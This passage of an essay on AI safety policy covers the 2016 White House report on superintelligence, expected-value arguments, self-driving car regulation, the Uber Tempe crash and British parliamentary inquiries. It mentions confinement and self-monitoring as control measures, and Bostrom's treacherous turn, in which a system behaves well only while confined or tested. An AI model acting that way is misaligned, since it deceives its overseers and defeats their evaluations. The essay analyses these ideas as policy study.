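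Some of their other evidence fits less well. A footnote to the sentence about the consensus says that expert opinion on when general AI will arrive ranges from 2030 to centuries from now. In 2016, the year 2030 was only 14 years off. Later, the report cites a 2014 survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half of the respondents thought general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040.

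A researcher who in 2016 gave even odds of general AI by 2040 could not easily also call it "very unlikely" before late 2036. As a rough calculation, if the yearly chance were constant over those 24 years, the chance of general AI within the first 20 would be 1 − 0.5^(20/24), or about 44%. If the yearly chance instead started at zero and rose steadily, the figure would still be about 38%. To hold both views, the researcher would have to think that general AI would almost certainly not arrive before late 2036 but would quite possibly arrive in the next four years.

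The White House report had grounds for calling the survey's predictions "highly uncertain". It cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another review, of 95 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, found that most forecasters had expected general AI within 20 years of their prediction. But if nobody can forecast general AI well, a forecast that it is more than 20 years away is as doubtful as one that it will arrive sooner. Experts had also recently underestimated progress, and the report itself said that the pace of improvement from 2011 to 2015 had surprised them. Over those years, the best system's error rate on a popular image recognition test fell from 26% to 3.5%, below the human rate of about 5%.

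"At least decades" was a reasonable best guess in 2016. But the committee's argument requires something closer to a guarantee, because putting off a danger is safe only if there will be time to deal with it later. As of October 2026, half of the 20 years given in the cover letter remain.

### The same policies either way

The report's argument depends mainly on the claim that the policies are almost identical. If that were true, officials could ignore the debate about superintelligence, since it would not affect their decisions.

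Some measures address present problems and would also help people keep control of more capable systems. AAAI's suggestion to limit the speed and scale of AI decisions is one example, since high-speed trading already gave a reason for such limits. Better testing and computer security are similar, and a government should want them even if it sets superintelligence aside.

The difficult cases are measures that would be wasteful if the fears are unfounded but very valuable if they are justified. The table shows the value of one such measure in both situations, using numbers invented for illustration.

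| | Fears unfounded | Fears justified |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the extra measure | −1 | +100 |
| Do without it | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the fears are justified. On average the measure yields 100*p* − (1 − *p*) = 101*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. A measure that loses *c* if the fears are unjustified and gains *g* if they are justified is worth adopting when *p* exceeds *c*/(*c* + *g*). So a government that put the probability at 5% should adopt the measure in the table, and one that put it at 0.1% should not. Policy would then depend on whether the fears are justified, which is what the committee denied. The committee's claim therefore holds only if there are no such measures, or few enough to be exceptions allowed by the word "almost".

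An obvious objection is that this reasoning could justify government spending on any disaster somebody can imagine, if the assumed gain were raised from 100 to, say, a million. This is a fair criticism, and part of the answer is to account for how likely the measure is to work. If it would help in only one case out of ten, the threshold in the example rises from 1% to about 10%. In 2016 nobody could say how well the safety methods of the day would work on a machine built decades later. But someone who argues this way accepts that extra measures exist and doubts that they are worth the money, which is a different argument from the committee's.

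*White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) proposed a measure of this kind about six weeks after the report came out. Bill Hibbard, who had published a book called *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful systems as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. By his account, the White House had recommended only open data standards and transparency about AI that state and local governments use with federal funding.

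Hibbard thought these recommendations were weak because the drafters had underestimated AI. They had noted that many people compared its promise to the effects of mobile computing, while he compared it to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the drafters knew better and didn't want to alarm anyone, but he gave no evidence. He worried more about inequality than about a rogue machine. He expected that people would buy artificial brains of different sizes, that those with the largest would become the richest and buy even larger ones, and that ordinary humans would eventually be unable to follow the most important policy discussions.

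Hibbard accepted that his rules would meet serious objections, since openness about how AI works could help criminals and deprive companies and armies of their advantages. Whether a government should adopt the rules depends on his forecast of how much AI will matter, which one can doubt. If AI turned out to matter about as much as the mobile phone, the government would have accepted those harms for little benefit, but if Hibbard was right, the benefits would have easily outweighed them.

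The council's own research plan is another example. It recommends "pursuing research on general-purpose artificial intelligence" as part of its first strategy. The government has to decide in its present budgets how quickly to fund this research relative to safety research, and that decision depends on whether the fears are justified. If they are, the government should at least want the safety research to be ahead. Otherwise it has good reason to pay for general AI and get it sooner.

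The best defence of the committee is that it was writing only about the near to medium term. Even a government certain that superintelligence was coming could leave its policies unchanged for now if it had time to change them later. But that holds only if the government is warned before it needs to start work. In the research plan, the task force stressed how slowly basic research produces results. It wrote that the foundations of both the World Wide Web and deep learning, the method behind most recent AI successes, went back to the 1960s and took more than 30 years of continued research to mature. If a way of controlling very capable machines took as long, and general AI arrived in 2040, work on it should have begun before 2010.

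### Practising on present risks

Third, the committee claimed that work on current "security, privacy, and safety risks" was the best way to build capacity for longer-term ones. There is a good case for this. Amodei and colleagues had argued that experiments on existing systems would help with both kinds of risk, and an agency that has never dealt with a faulty AI system is unlikely to deal well with a dangerous one. It is less clear how privacy work would help control a superintelligent machine.

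Two of the responses that MIRI excerpted explain what may be missing. Andrew Critch of MIRI thought that building something and seeing what happens was useful for the time being, but not for the final development of superintelligent machines. At that stage, he thought, people would need a theory that lets them reason about a machine before they run it, even as a test. Experience with present systems mostly makes people better at building and watching. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that over the very long term AI systems would need to understand their users' values and be aligned with them. He thought public funding could help researchers work on that problem early instead of reacting to serious problems after they occurred.

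The committee's phrase about investing in research on longer-term capabilities "and how their challenges might be managed" allowed for both of them. The policy report gives no details of that research, but the research plan gives some.

### The long-term paragraph in the research plan

The last part of the plan's fourth strategy is headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" and is two sentences long. In the first, the task force wrote that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to its own code. This is the first step of the intelligence explosion as the policy report describes it. The task force gave no date for it and did not mention science fiction or dystopias.

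In the second sentence it called for research on four things. The first is a self-monitoring architecture, which checks whether a system's behaviour is still consistent with its designers' original goals. Such a monitor could catch a system that drifts from them. It would not help if the designers had written down the wrong goals, because it would be checking the system's behaviour against those.

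Confinement means not releasing a system while people evaluate it. This gives them time, and a system that fails the evaluation has done no damage outside. But if the system behaves well only because it is confined, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the evaluators also need a way to distinguish that from real good behaviour.

The third item is value learning, which the Future of Humanity Institute had also recommended. The last is a value framework that is "provably resistant to self-modification". A system that can rewrite its own code might also rewrite its goals, so the researchers would need a mathematical proof that the goals survive any change the system makes to itself.

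The committee's advice to practise on present risks works for some longer-term problems but not others. Computer security specialists already had experience isolating suspicious software, and developers could try out value learning on ordinary products. But the systems of 2016 did not redesign themselves, so researchers had no way to practise keeping a system's goals intact through a redesign.

The paragraph ties the danger to self-modification, a narrower concern than researchers had. A system that never changes its own code could still have an incentive to avoid being switched off, and interruptibility is not on the list. Even so, the task force took several ideas from research on long-term misalignment and named them as work for the federal government to support.

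The council released the two documents together, and they don't strictly contradict each other. The committee had asked for research on longer-term capabilities, and the task force stated that its plan "does not set policy on the research or use of AI technologies". Together they imply that the risk was serious enough to study but not to regulate. That position is coherent because research is fairly cheap and a government can stop funding it, whereas rules are expensive for the people who must follow them.

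The research plan weakens the committee's claim that the government should adopt "almost" the same policies whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified. The task force recommended work on proofs about the goals of self-modifying machines, which is useful mainly if the fears have some basis. The committee could fairly reply that "almost" allows for such exceptions.

Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of IARPA chaired the task force. The plan lists the task force's members and contributors but does not identify who wrote each paragraph, so the long-term paragraph cannot safely be credited to either of them. Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology was both a member of the task force and co-chair of the subcommittee that developed the policy report, so a lack of contact between the two groups is unlikely to explain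 the difference between the texts.

The plan's paragraph probably had fewer readers than the policy report's deferral. The Computing Research Association (2016) noted within days that the plan had "received less press" than the report. Specialists did read the plan, and AAAI (2018) called it "a significant document" when the government later asked for comments.

### What the drafters recommended instead

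Recommendation 13 is that the government prioritize basic and long-term AI research, because private companies are unlikely to invest in it. "Long-term" refers to how long the research takes to pay off, and the recommendation doesn't mention safety. The plan's two recommendations are to develop a framework for coordinating research spending and to study the research workforce. Neither document made a separate recommendation for the investment that was part of the committee's argument, or assigned it money or a responsible agency.

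The report was more definite about monitoring progress toward general AI. At the workshops, officials had asked researchers how the government could tell that it was getting close. Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually, and would look for a single system that handles many loosely defined tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others would look for one method that could replace several separate ones. The rest pointed to particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned on one task to another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

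Three recommendations followed from this:

- Recommendation 10: the subcommittee on machine learning and AI should monitor developments, report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones, and update the list of milestones as expert opinion changes.
- Recommendation 11: the government should monitor AI in other countries, again with attention to milestones.
- Recommendation 12: industry should keep the government informed of its progress, including whether it is likely to reach a milestone soon.

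The drafters also suggested improving forecasts by surveying experts repeatedly to track changes in their opinions, and by running prediction markets, where people with accurate forecasts make money.

Obama expressed a similar idea in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted. He said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing on the horizon. He thought that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to work out what to do.

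A government that doesn't know when a danger will arrive can defer action more safely if it monitors for warning signs, but monitoring is useful only if somebody decides how to respond to them. None of the three recommendations ties a milestone to an action, such as increasing funding for safety research or reviewing the policy. They also don't rank the milestones, although one could come decades before another. Since then, chatbots have used a single model to translate Chinese into French and write Russian verse, while the housecleaning robot has yet to appear. The 2016 list gives no guidance on how to interpret this uneven progress.

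In 2016 academics and commercial laboratories published most of their basic research, so the government could monitor progress largely by reading it. The White House report warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive. Its only answer was Recommendation 12, which relied on companies to volunteer the information. The recommendations also came three months before Obama left office, so people who hadn't written them would have to do most of the monitoring.

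### The sceptics, and the reception

Many organisations responding to the White House's request for comments wanted less said about superintelligence. AAAI, in the passages that MIRI selected, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of the idea in Bostrom's book. It thought successes like Watson and AlphaGo had misled people into believing that AI systems had general intelligence. ACM SIGAI, the Association for Computing Machinery's interest group on AI, wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never happen. It blamed media that quoted non-expert celebrities.

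Both groups represent AI researchers, and both worried that frightened politicians might restrict research. AAAI asked the government not to curtail it "because of false perceptions of threat". ACM SIGAI was just as concerned about exaggerated hopes, since people who overrate AI may use it carelessly, and their later disappointment could cause a backlash. AAAI was sceptical about superintelligence, but in the same response it called for research to make AI safer and wrote that nobody yet knew how to embed moral values in machines.

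The US Chamber of Commerce gave a weaker argument, which addressed fears from films rather than researchers' concerns. It claimed that fears of rogue AI depend on machines becoming sentient, with "a will and consciousness" of their own, and that AI operates within the parameters humans permit. But a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess has no will or consciousness and stays within its parameters. It does harm because its designers chose the wrong parameters.

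The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made a better point in ruder language. It wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belong in novels and "high-school debate clubs". It argued that nobody had quantified the risk, so officials shouldn't talk as if it were known to exist. That is good advice about how to talk but incomplete advice about what to do, because a risk isn't zero just because nobody has measured it, and in the table above even 1% was enough to matter.

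The full set of responses that White House OSTP published includes one from William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, another think tank. It sorts the risks of AI by the three causes given in "Concrete Problems", the explanation that the White House drafters left out. Rinehart used it to argue against regulation. He reasoned that no single set of rules could fit every field, since the three problems would look different in medicine and in weather forecasting. He also proposed that regulators first be required to document actual harm to consumers, a test that a danger decades away could never pass, however likely it was.

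The Center for Data Innovation went furthest, asking the White House to take an active role in dispelling "alarmist myths", including the idea that AI could eradicate the human race. The committee instead described the fear, called the risks speculative, and postponed dealing with them. Its reference to a consensus that general AI was decades away is close to what ACM SIGAI had written, but the passage cites none of the responses, and the same view was fairly common at the workshops.

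Some companies were relaxed about general AI, but Boeing's Manuel Beltran wrote that it had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and called for long-term work on its ethics. He was even more worried about copying human brains into software, which he thought would let the richest and most powerful people multiply their influence.

After publication, people on both sides of the argument praised the same four paragraphs. MIRI, which existed to study the danger that the committee had deferred, called the result "very promising", noting that the White House had acknowledged the discussion of AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. Others were dismissing MIRI's subject as one for debate clubs, so even this short passage was progress for the organisation. MIRI was also pleased that the footnotes cited its review of 95 AI predictions.

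Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh wrote in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) that the drafters had "wisely" ignored the Singularity, his term for general AI that exceeds human intelligence and replaces people as the dominant species. "Ignored" is an exaggeration, since Bundy himself summarised the committee's two main reasons for setting the Singularity aside. He agreed with both. He called narrow AI systems idiot savants and saw no sign that progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future.

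Bundy complained that the report repeatedly left difficult questions, such as the effect of AI on jobs and the policy on autonomous weapons, to others. He also thought it had missed why the public found the Singularity plausible. Before AI, every intelligent thing people had met was an animal with some general intelligence, so they naturally assumed that a machine that played Go at world level could at least drive a car. Bundy believed that people could not debate the dangers sensibly until they understood why this assumption was wrong. The report had made much the same point about extrapolating from a single task, but in a footnote.

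## Self-driving cars as the model for AI safety policy, 2016 to 2019

Companies were already testing self-driving cars on public roads when the White House set superintelligence aside in October 2016. The National Science and Technology Council's policy report used self-driving cars and drones as the only case study in its chapter on regulation.

Cars suited the accident framing. They are physical products, and they already had a regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which could order recalls. Governments also count road deaths, so in principle anyone could check whether self-driving cars drove more safely than people. The Pittsburgh workshop's organisers had also chosen an autonomous vehicle as their example.

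### Starting from existing rules

The council generally advised officials to start from existing law. If a risk falls "within the bounds of an existing regulatory regime", they should first ask whether the rules already address it, and then whether the rules need adapting for AI. They should count the risks that AI reduces as well as the ones it adds, and look for ways to lower the cost of any new rule that would slow useful products. Most people who had answered the White House's request for comments also favored this approach, and thought broad regulation of AI research or practice inadvisable.

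This advice was sensible for cars, but it offered no comparable procedure for risks that no agency regulated, such as long-term misalignment. An official who followed it would have found no rules for a system that resists being switched off, although rules for brakes existed.

The Federal Aviation Administration had just shown with drones how the approach could work. Its August 2016 rule let licensed operators fly drones under 55 pounds for non-recreational purposes, but only in daylight, at 400 feet or lower, within the operator's sight and not over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as it learned from experience how to do so safely.

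American drivers killed about one person per 100 million miles, and the council called matching that record "a formidable challenge". Nobody can write a short description of the driver's job. A program that simply obeys every traffic law will fail, because a good driver sometimes crosses a double yellow line to avoid an accident. Such cases are rare, but a self-driving car has to handle a great many of them to be as safe as a person, and a learning system is more reliable when its training data include similar cases. Airlines share data on incidents, but carmakers had no comparable system, so the council recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry on sharing more data.

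### Three federal policies in three years

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) came out on 20 September, three weeks before the White House report. It opens with the case for automation, citing 35,092 deaths on American roads in 2015 and a human choice or error in 94% of crashes. NHTSA issued guidance instead of binding rules because guidance was quicker.

The policy adopted six levels of automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

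| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drives |
| 1 | Sometimes helps with part of the driving | Drives |
| 2 | Does part of the driving | Watches the road and does the rest |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road in some conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives without help, in certain conditions only | Need not take over |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a person could | Need not drive |

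NHTSA drew its main line between levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the person to the machine.

It also asked each developer to define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. These include the road type, location, speed, weather and whether it is day or night. A system might be competent on dry motorways in daylight but not in a snowy town. If the system fails, or if a person doesn't take over when asked, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping safely.

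The policy's main instrument was a safety assessment letter covering 15 areas, including cybersecurity, crashworthiness, privacy and ethics. For each area, a company official would tick one of three boxes (meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable) and sign. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a company began testing a new feature on public roads, and a new letter after any significant software update. The letter was voluntary, though the agency said it might later become compulsory. At the time, the law let a company sell a self-driving car without NHTSA's approval if the car had a conventional design and met the ordinary vehicle standards. The agency could still recall the car afterwards.

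A year later, in September 2017, the new administration replaced the policy with NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which reduced the 15 areas to 12 by dropping privacy, registration and certification, and ethical considerations. It describes itself as "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism", and companies could choose whether to publish a safety self-assessment. NHTSA explained that no single standard yet existed for judging how a company handled each area, so each company was free to find its own method. That was a fair description of the technology in 2017, but it also meant that nobody outside the company would judge whether the method was any good.

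The October 2018 version, published after a test car had killed someone, extended the guidance to other parts of the Department of Transportation. It suggested that states consider requirements for the people who supervise test cars but gave no specific examples.

Other governments relied more on rules or principles. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in June 2017. It said that a state should license automated cars only if they promise less harm than human drivers, and that in an unavoidable crash the software must not choose victims by age, sex or other personal characteristics. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money from whoever was responsible. This is a practical way to handle opaque systems because victims don't have to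 prove what went wrong inside the software, but it does not directly prevent crashes.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Cars appealed as a model partly because the deaths they cause can be counted, but counting them takes a great deal of driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research institute RAND, examined whether developers could show by test driving alone that their cars were safe.

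Suppose people cause *r* deaths per mile, and a fleet drives *n* miles without killing anyone. If the fleet were really as dangerous as people, and deaths occurred independently, the chance of such a clean record would be about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, we need that chance to be at most 5%. This gives

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r*

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of the study, reports the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one person died during those miles, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

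In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 98.6% chance of driving that far without a death, so a record with no deaths at that point provided almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. RAND put reported injuries in 2013 at 77 per 100 million miles, and by the same formula about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. By the end of October 2023, Waymo's cars had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver, with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 2.8, or about 4 crashes where human drivers would have had 20. This record provided good evidence about injuries but almost none about deaths, because human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than 0.1 deaths over the same distance.

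The formula also holds only if the fleet stays the same. But developers change their software constantly, so miles driven with last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed new ways of testing and that regulation had to be adaptable.

Waiting for proof can also lead to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which Americans can buy cars 10% safer than the average driver from 2020. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and by 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In that scenario, a regulator who waited for near-perfect cars would have allowed deaths that the earlier cars could have prevented. The argument depends on early mistakes being small enough to learn from, which is a reasonable assumption for cars.

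### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the fullest account of the first crash in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign legal blame.

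At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, a Volvo fitted with a driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system's radar detected her about 350 feet ahead, 5.6 seconds before impact. The table shows what the software did in those 5.6 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
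|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
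| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier positions. A few seconds of that record would have shown something moving steadily across the road. Without it, the software took her either for a stationary object or for a vehicle or bicycle staying in its lane.

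Uber knew about jaywalkers but had not accounted for them in its self-driving cars' software. Its training course for the people who supervised the cars used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers, and the supervisors told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones.

The car's behaviour in the last 1.2 seconds followed from its braking design. The engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking. When the software detected one, it held back the brakes for a second, without alerting the supervisor, so that it could check the hazard or she could take over. The engineers had added this delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the emergency persisted, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed, provided that this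 could still prevent a collision. If it could not, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently, and would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved the woman, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies told investigators that the systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. These reasons are more technical than the commercial pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described in Lawfare, though both may have played a part. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the results probably overstate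 how well the system would have performed.

That left the supervisor to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about a second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

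The board named the supervisor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but blamed much of that failure on "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that usually works. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. In the autumn of 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the supervisor. Its self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, full-time safety manager or formal safety plan. The board found that the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight also contributed to the crash.

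### Whether the system behaved in an unintended way

The White House report had described safety as avoiding "unintended behavior". That phrase fits the misclassifications well enough, since nobody at Uber wanted the software to classify a woman as a vehicle. It fits much of the rest badly, because people had intended most of the behaviour that led to her death, though not the death itself. The software discarded the tracking history, held back the brakes for a second and then did not brake hard, all as its engineers had designed it to do. The car reported no faults in its sensors or systems.

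The 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues fits the case better because it attributes accidents to poor design as well as malfunction. But an engineer who takes "design" to mean software design will still miss the staffing decision, the unwatched video and the missing safety manager. The NTSB treated the software as part of a larger system that included the supervisor, the company and the state government.

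Uber's repairs support the wider reading of the crash. It changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, to allow for jaywalkers, and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The company also put a second person back in the car, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and set up a separate safety department. Its engineers moved their radar to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority, so the incompatibility between the two systems could have been solved before the crash.

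The crash also shows the weakness of relying on human control. Officials tended to treat a person who can step in as the final safeguard. Uber's car had a trained operator with a clear view and a working brake pedal, but she did not prevent the crash. A requirement for human control achieves little if the person must sit through hours of uneventful driving and then react within a few seconds.

Some sociologists doubt that better engineering can prevent every such accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In these systems, parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. On this theory, extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add more interacting parts. Matthijs Maas applied the theory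 to AI in a 2018 paper on "normal AI accidents", arguing that even narrow AI is prone to them because it is often opaque, tightly coupled to other systems and used in competitive settings.

The Tempe crash partly fits normal accident theory. Two safety systems, each useful alone, could interfere with each other, so the engineers switched one off. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which left a person almost no time to recover. But an ordinary safety manager could easily have foreseen that a bored supervisor would look at her phone, since Uber had already caught 18 of its supervisors breaking its phone policy in under a year. The theory is more worrying for systems whose parts interact in ways that no such manager would think to check.

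### What carries over to general AI

Staged testing carries over fairly well from self-driving cars to general AI. A developer can let a new system work in a narrow set of conditions and widen them as evidence accumulates, as the aviation agency planned for drones. After the crash, Uber restricted its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. A general AI system could likewise start with few permissions, little access to the outside world and close monitoring.

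Accident investigation also transfers to other AI systems, perhaps better than anything else on the list. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because the car had recorded what its software perceived and planned, and because investigators who worked for neither Uber nor Arizona could get the data. Their report changed the explanation of the crash from a distracted safety driver to a badly run test programme. An AI developer could keep similar records, though a language model's behaviour would be harder to explain from a log of its outputs than a car's is from a list of its classifications.

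Safety cases can carry over too, if an independent party reviews them. The NTSB complained that nobody could evaluate a driving system from NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments. It recommended that NHTSA require the assessments from every company testing on public roads and judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

Other features of the model depend on driving being a limited task. Driving is complicated, but a developer can still list the roads, speeds and weather in which a car will work, which make up its operational design domain. For general AI, that domain would be more or less everything people do with their minds, so testers could cover only a sample of it.

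The harm from a car crash, though terrible for the people involved, is also limited to one place, and the company can stop the fleet the next morning, as Uber did. A flaw in shared software could cause many crashes before anyone noticed, but regulators could still count them and act. They can't rely on counting failures when a single one would be a catastrophe. Suppose a government wanted 95% confidence that each use of some very capable system carried less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. The formula for cars would require about 30,000 uses without a disaster, and the system could fail that test only by causing one.

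Finally, a self-driving car does not try to evade human oversight. Uber's system performed badly, but it didn't hide its errors from the engineers or stop the supervisor from taking the wheel. The mileage calculation assumes that a car behaves the same way in testing as in use, and the investigation assumes that the car did not falsify its records. A system that behaved well only to get released, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, could drive 275 million test miles safely and still be dangerous in use.

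### The rules since 2019

In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and the comparison between Waymo and human drivers relies on those reports. The reports filled part of the gap in shared data that the White House had pointed out in 2016. They did not provide the review before testing that the NTSB had asked for, because companies file them only after a crash. NHTSA loosened the reporting requirements in June 2025.

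In September 2025 the Department of Transportation announced plans to amend vehicle standards that assume a human driver, including those on gear displays and windscreen wipers, with proposals scheduled for 2026. This approach matches the White House's 2016 advice to keep existing rules and adapt them where they fit AI poorly. But going into 2026, the United States still had no federal standard for testing whether a car's software could drive.

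## British parliamentary inquiries, 2016 to 2018

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House policy report. Like that report, it has a part headed "Safety and Control" and treats safety mainly as checking that systems do what people intended. The MPs had agreed their text on 13 September, so they can't have copied the American report, but they knew about the White House workshops, one of which had "Safety and Control" in its title.

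The British report is easier to trace to its sources than the American one. The committee published its written evidence and hearing transcripts, and the report's footnotes cite witnesses by paragraph or question number. Readers can therefore compare what the MPs heard about long-term risk with what they wrote.

### An inquiry about narrow AI

The committee had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The government could not produce one, so the MPs opened an inquiry in March 2016. They asked for evidence on jobs, economic opportunities, research funding and, last, "social, legal and ethical issues". They received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind in London.

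The MPs took their working definition of AI, "intelligent software that specializes in a single area or task", from *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), a submission on behalf of the group Transpolitica. The definition was true of the systems of 2016, and the MPs said that it described AI "as it currently stands". But it put general AI outside the main subject before the discussion of safety began. The Future of Humanity Institute had advised against something similar. By its own summary, its evidence urged governments not to act on an unstated assumption that AI's capability has a clear upper limit.

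The introduction discusses general AI in three sentences before turning to robots. The MPs wrote that nobody had developed it yet and that people still debated when it might arrive and whether it was possible. They then quoted Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who thought that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever".

The British MPs quoted a severe warning but neither accepted nor answered it, whereas the White House gave a testable argument for deferring the risk.

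### Checking a system that keeps changing

The MPs began their safety discussion by saying that AI should be "operating as intended" and that "unwanted, or unpredictable, behaviours" should not arise "either by accident or maliciously". The word "maliciously" adds misuse, which Amodei and colleagues had left out of their definition of an accident. For both accidents and misuse, the MPs proposed verifying that the system functions correctly. Verification can help against an attacker who tampers with a system, but it does little to stop someone from using a correctly functioning system to do harm.

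"Unpredictable" is also a questionable addition, because the committee's wording doesn't distinguish surprising methods from harmful ones. A few paragraphs later, the MPs described a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol that was so odd that commentators assumed the program had malfunctioned. The move was unpredictable, but AlphaGo won the game, as its makers intended. People use learning systems partly because they find answers nobody thought of, so engineers need a way to allow surprising methods while still excluding harmful ones.

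Most of the discussion concerns verification and validation. The AI researchers' association (AAAI) and the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC) said in a joint submission that people should be able to prove, test and measure a system's safety before deploying it. Other witnesses warned that nobody knew how to do this for a system that keeps learning. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, saw "no clear paths" to verifying systems whose behaviour changes over time.

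Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016 that engineers willing to pay for the tools could now largely prove "safety and liveness properties" for software that stays the same (*Oral evidence*, 2016). A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as a lift opening its doors between floors, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the lift arriving when called.

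The proof covers only the program that the engineers examined, so it may not hold once the lift learns from its passengers and changes its own rules. The engineers could try to prove that every program the lift might end up running is also safe, but there may be far too many to check. Jennings said that scientists did not know how to solve this problem in general.

Stephen Muggleton, who represented AAAI, wanted methods for finding exactly where a learning system had failed, so that engineers could retrain it. This is ordinary accident prevention, and it depends on somebody noticing the failure. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, thought his colleagues had the wrong priorities because they had concentrated on "achieving slightly better performance on well-defined problems" and treated understanding the resulting algorithms as secondary.

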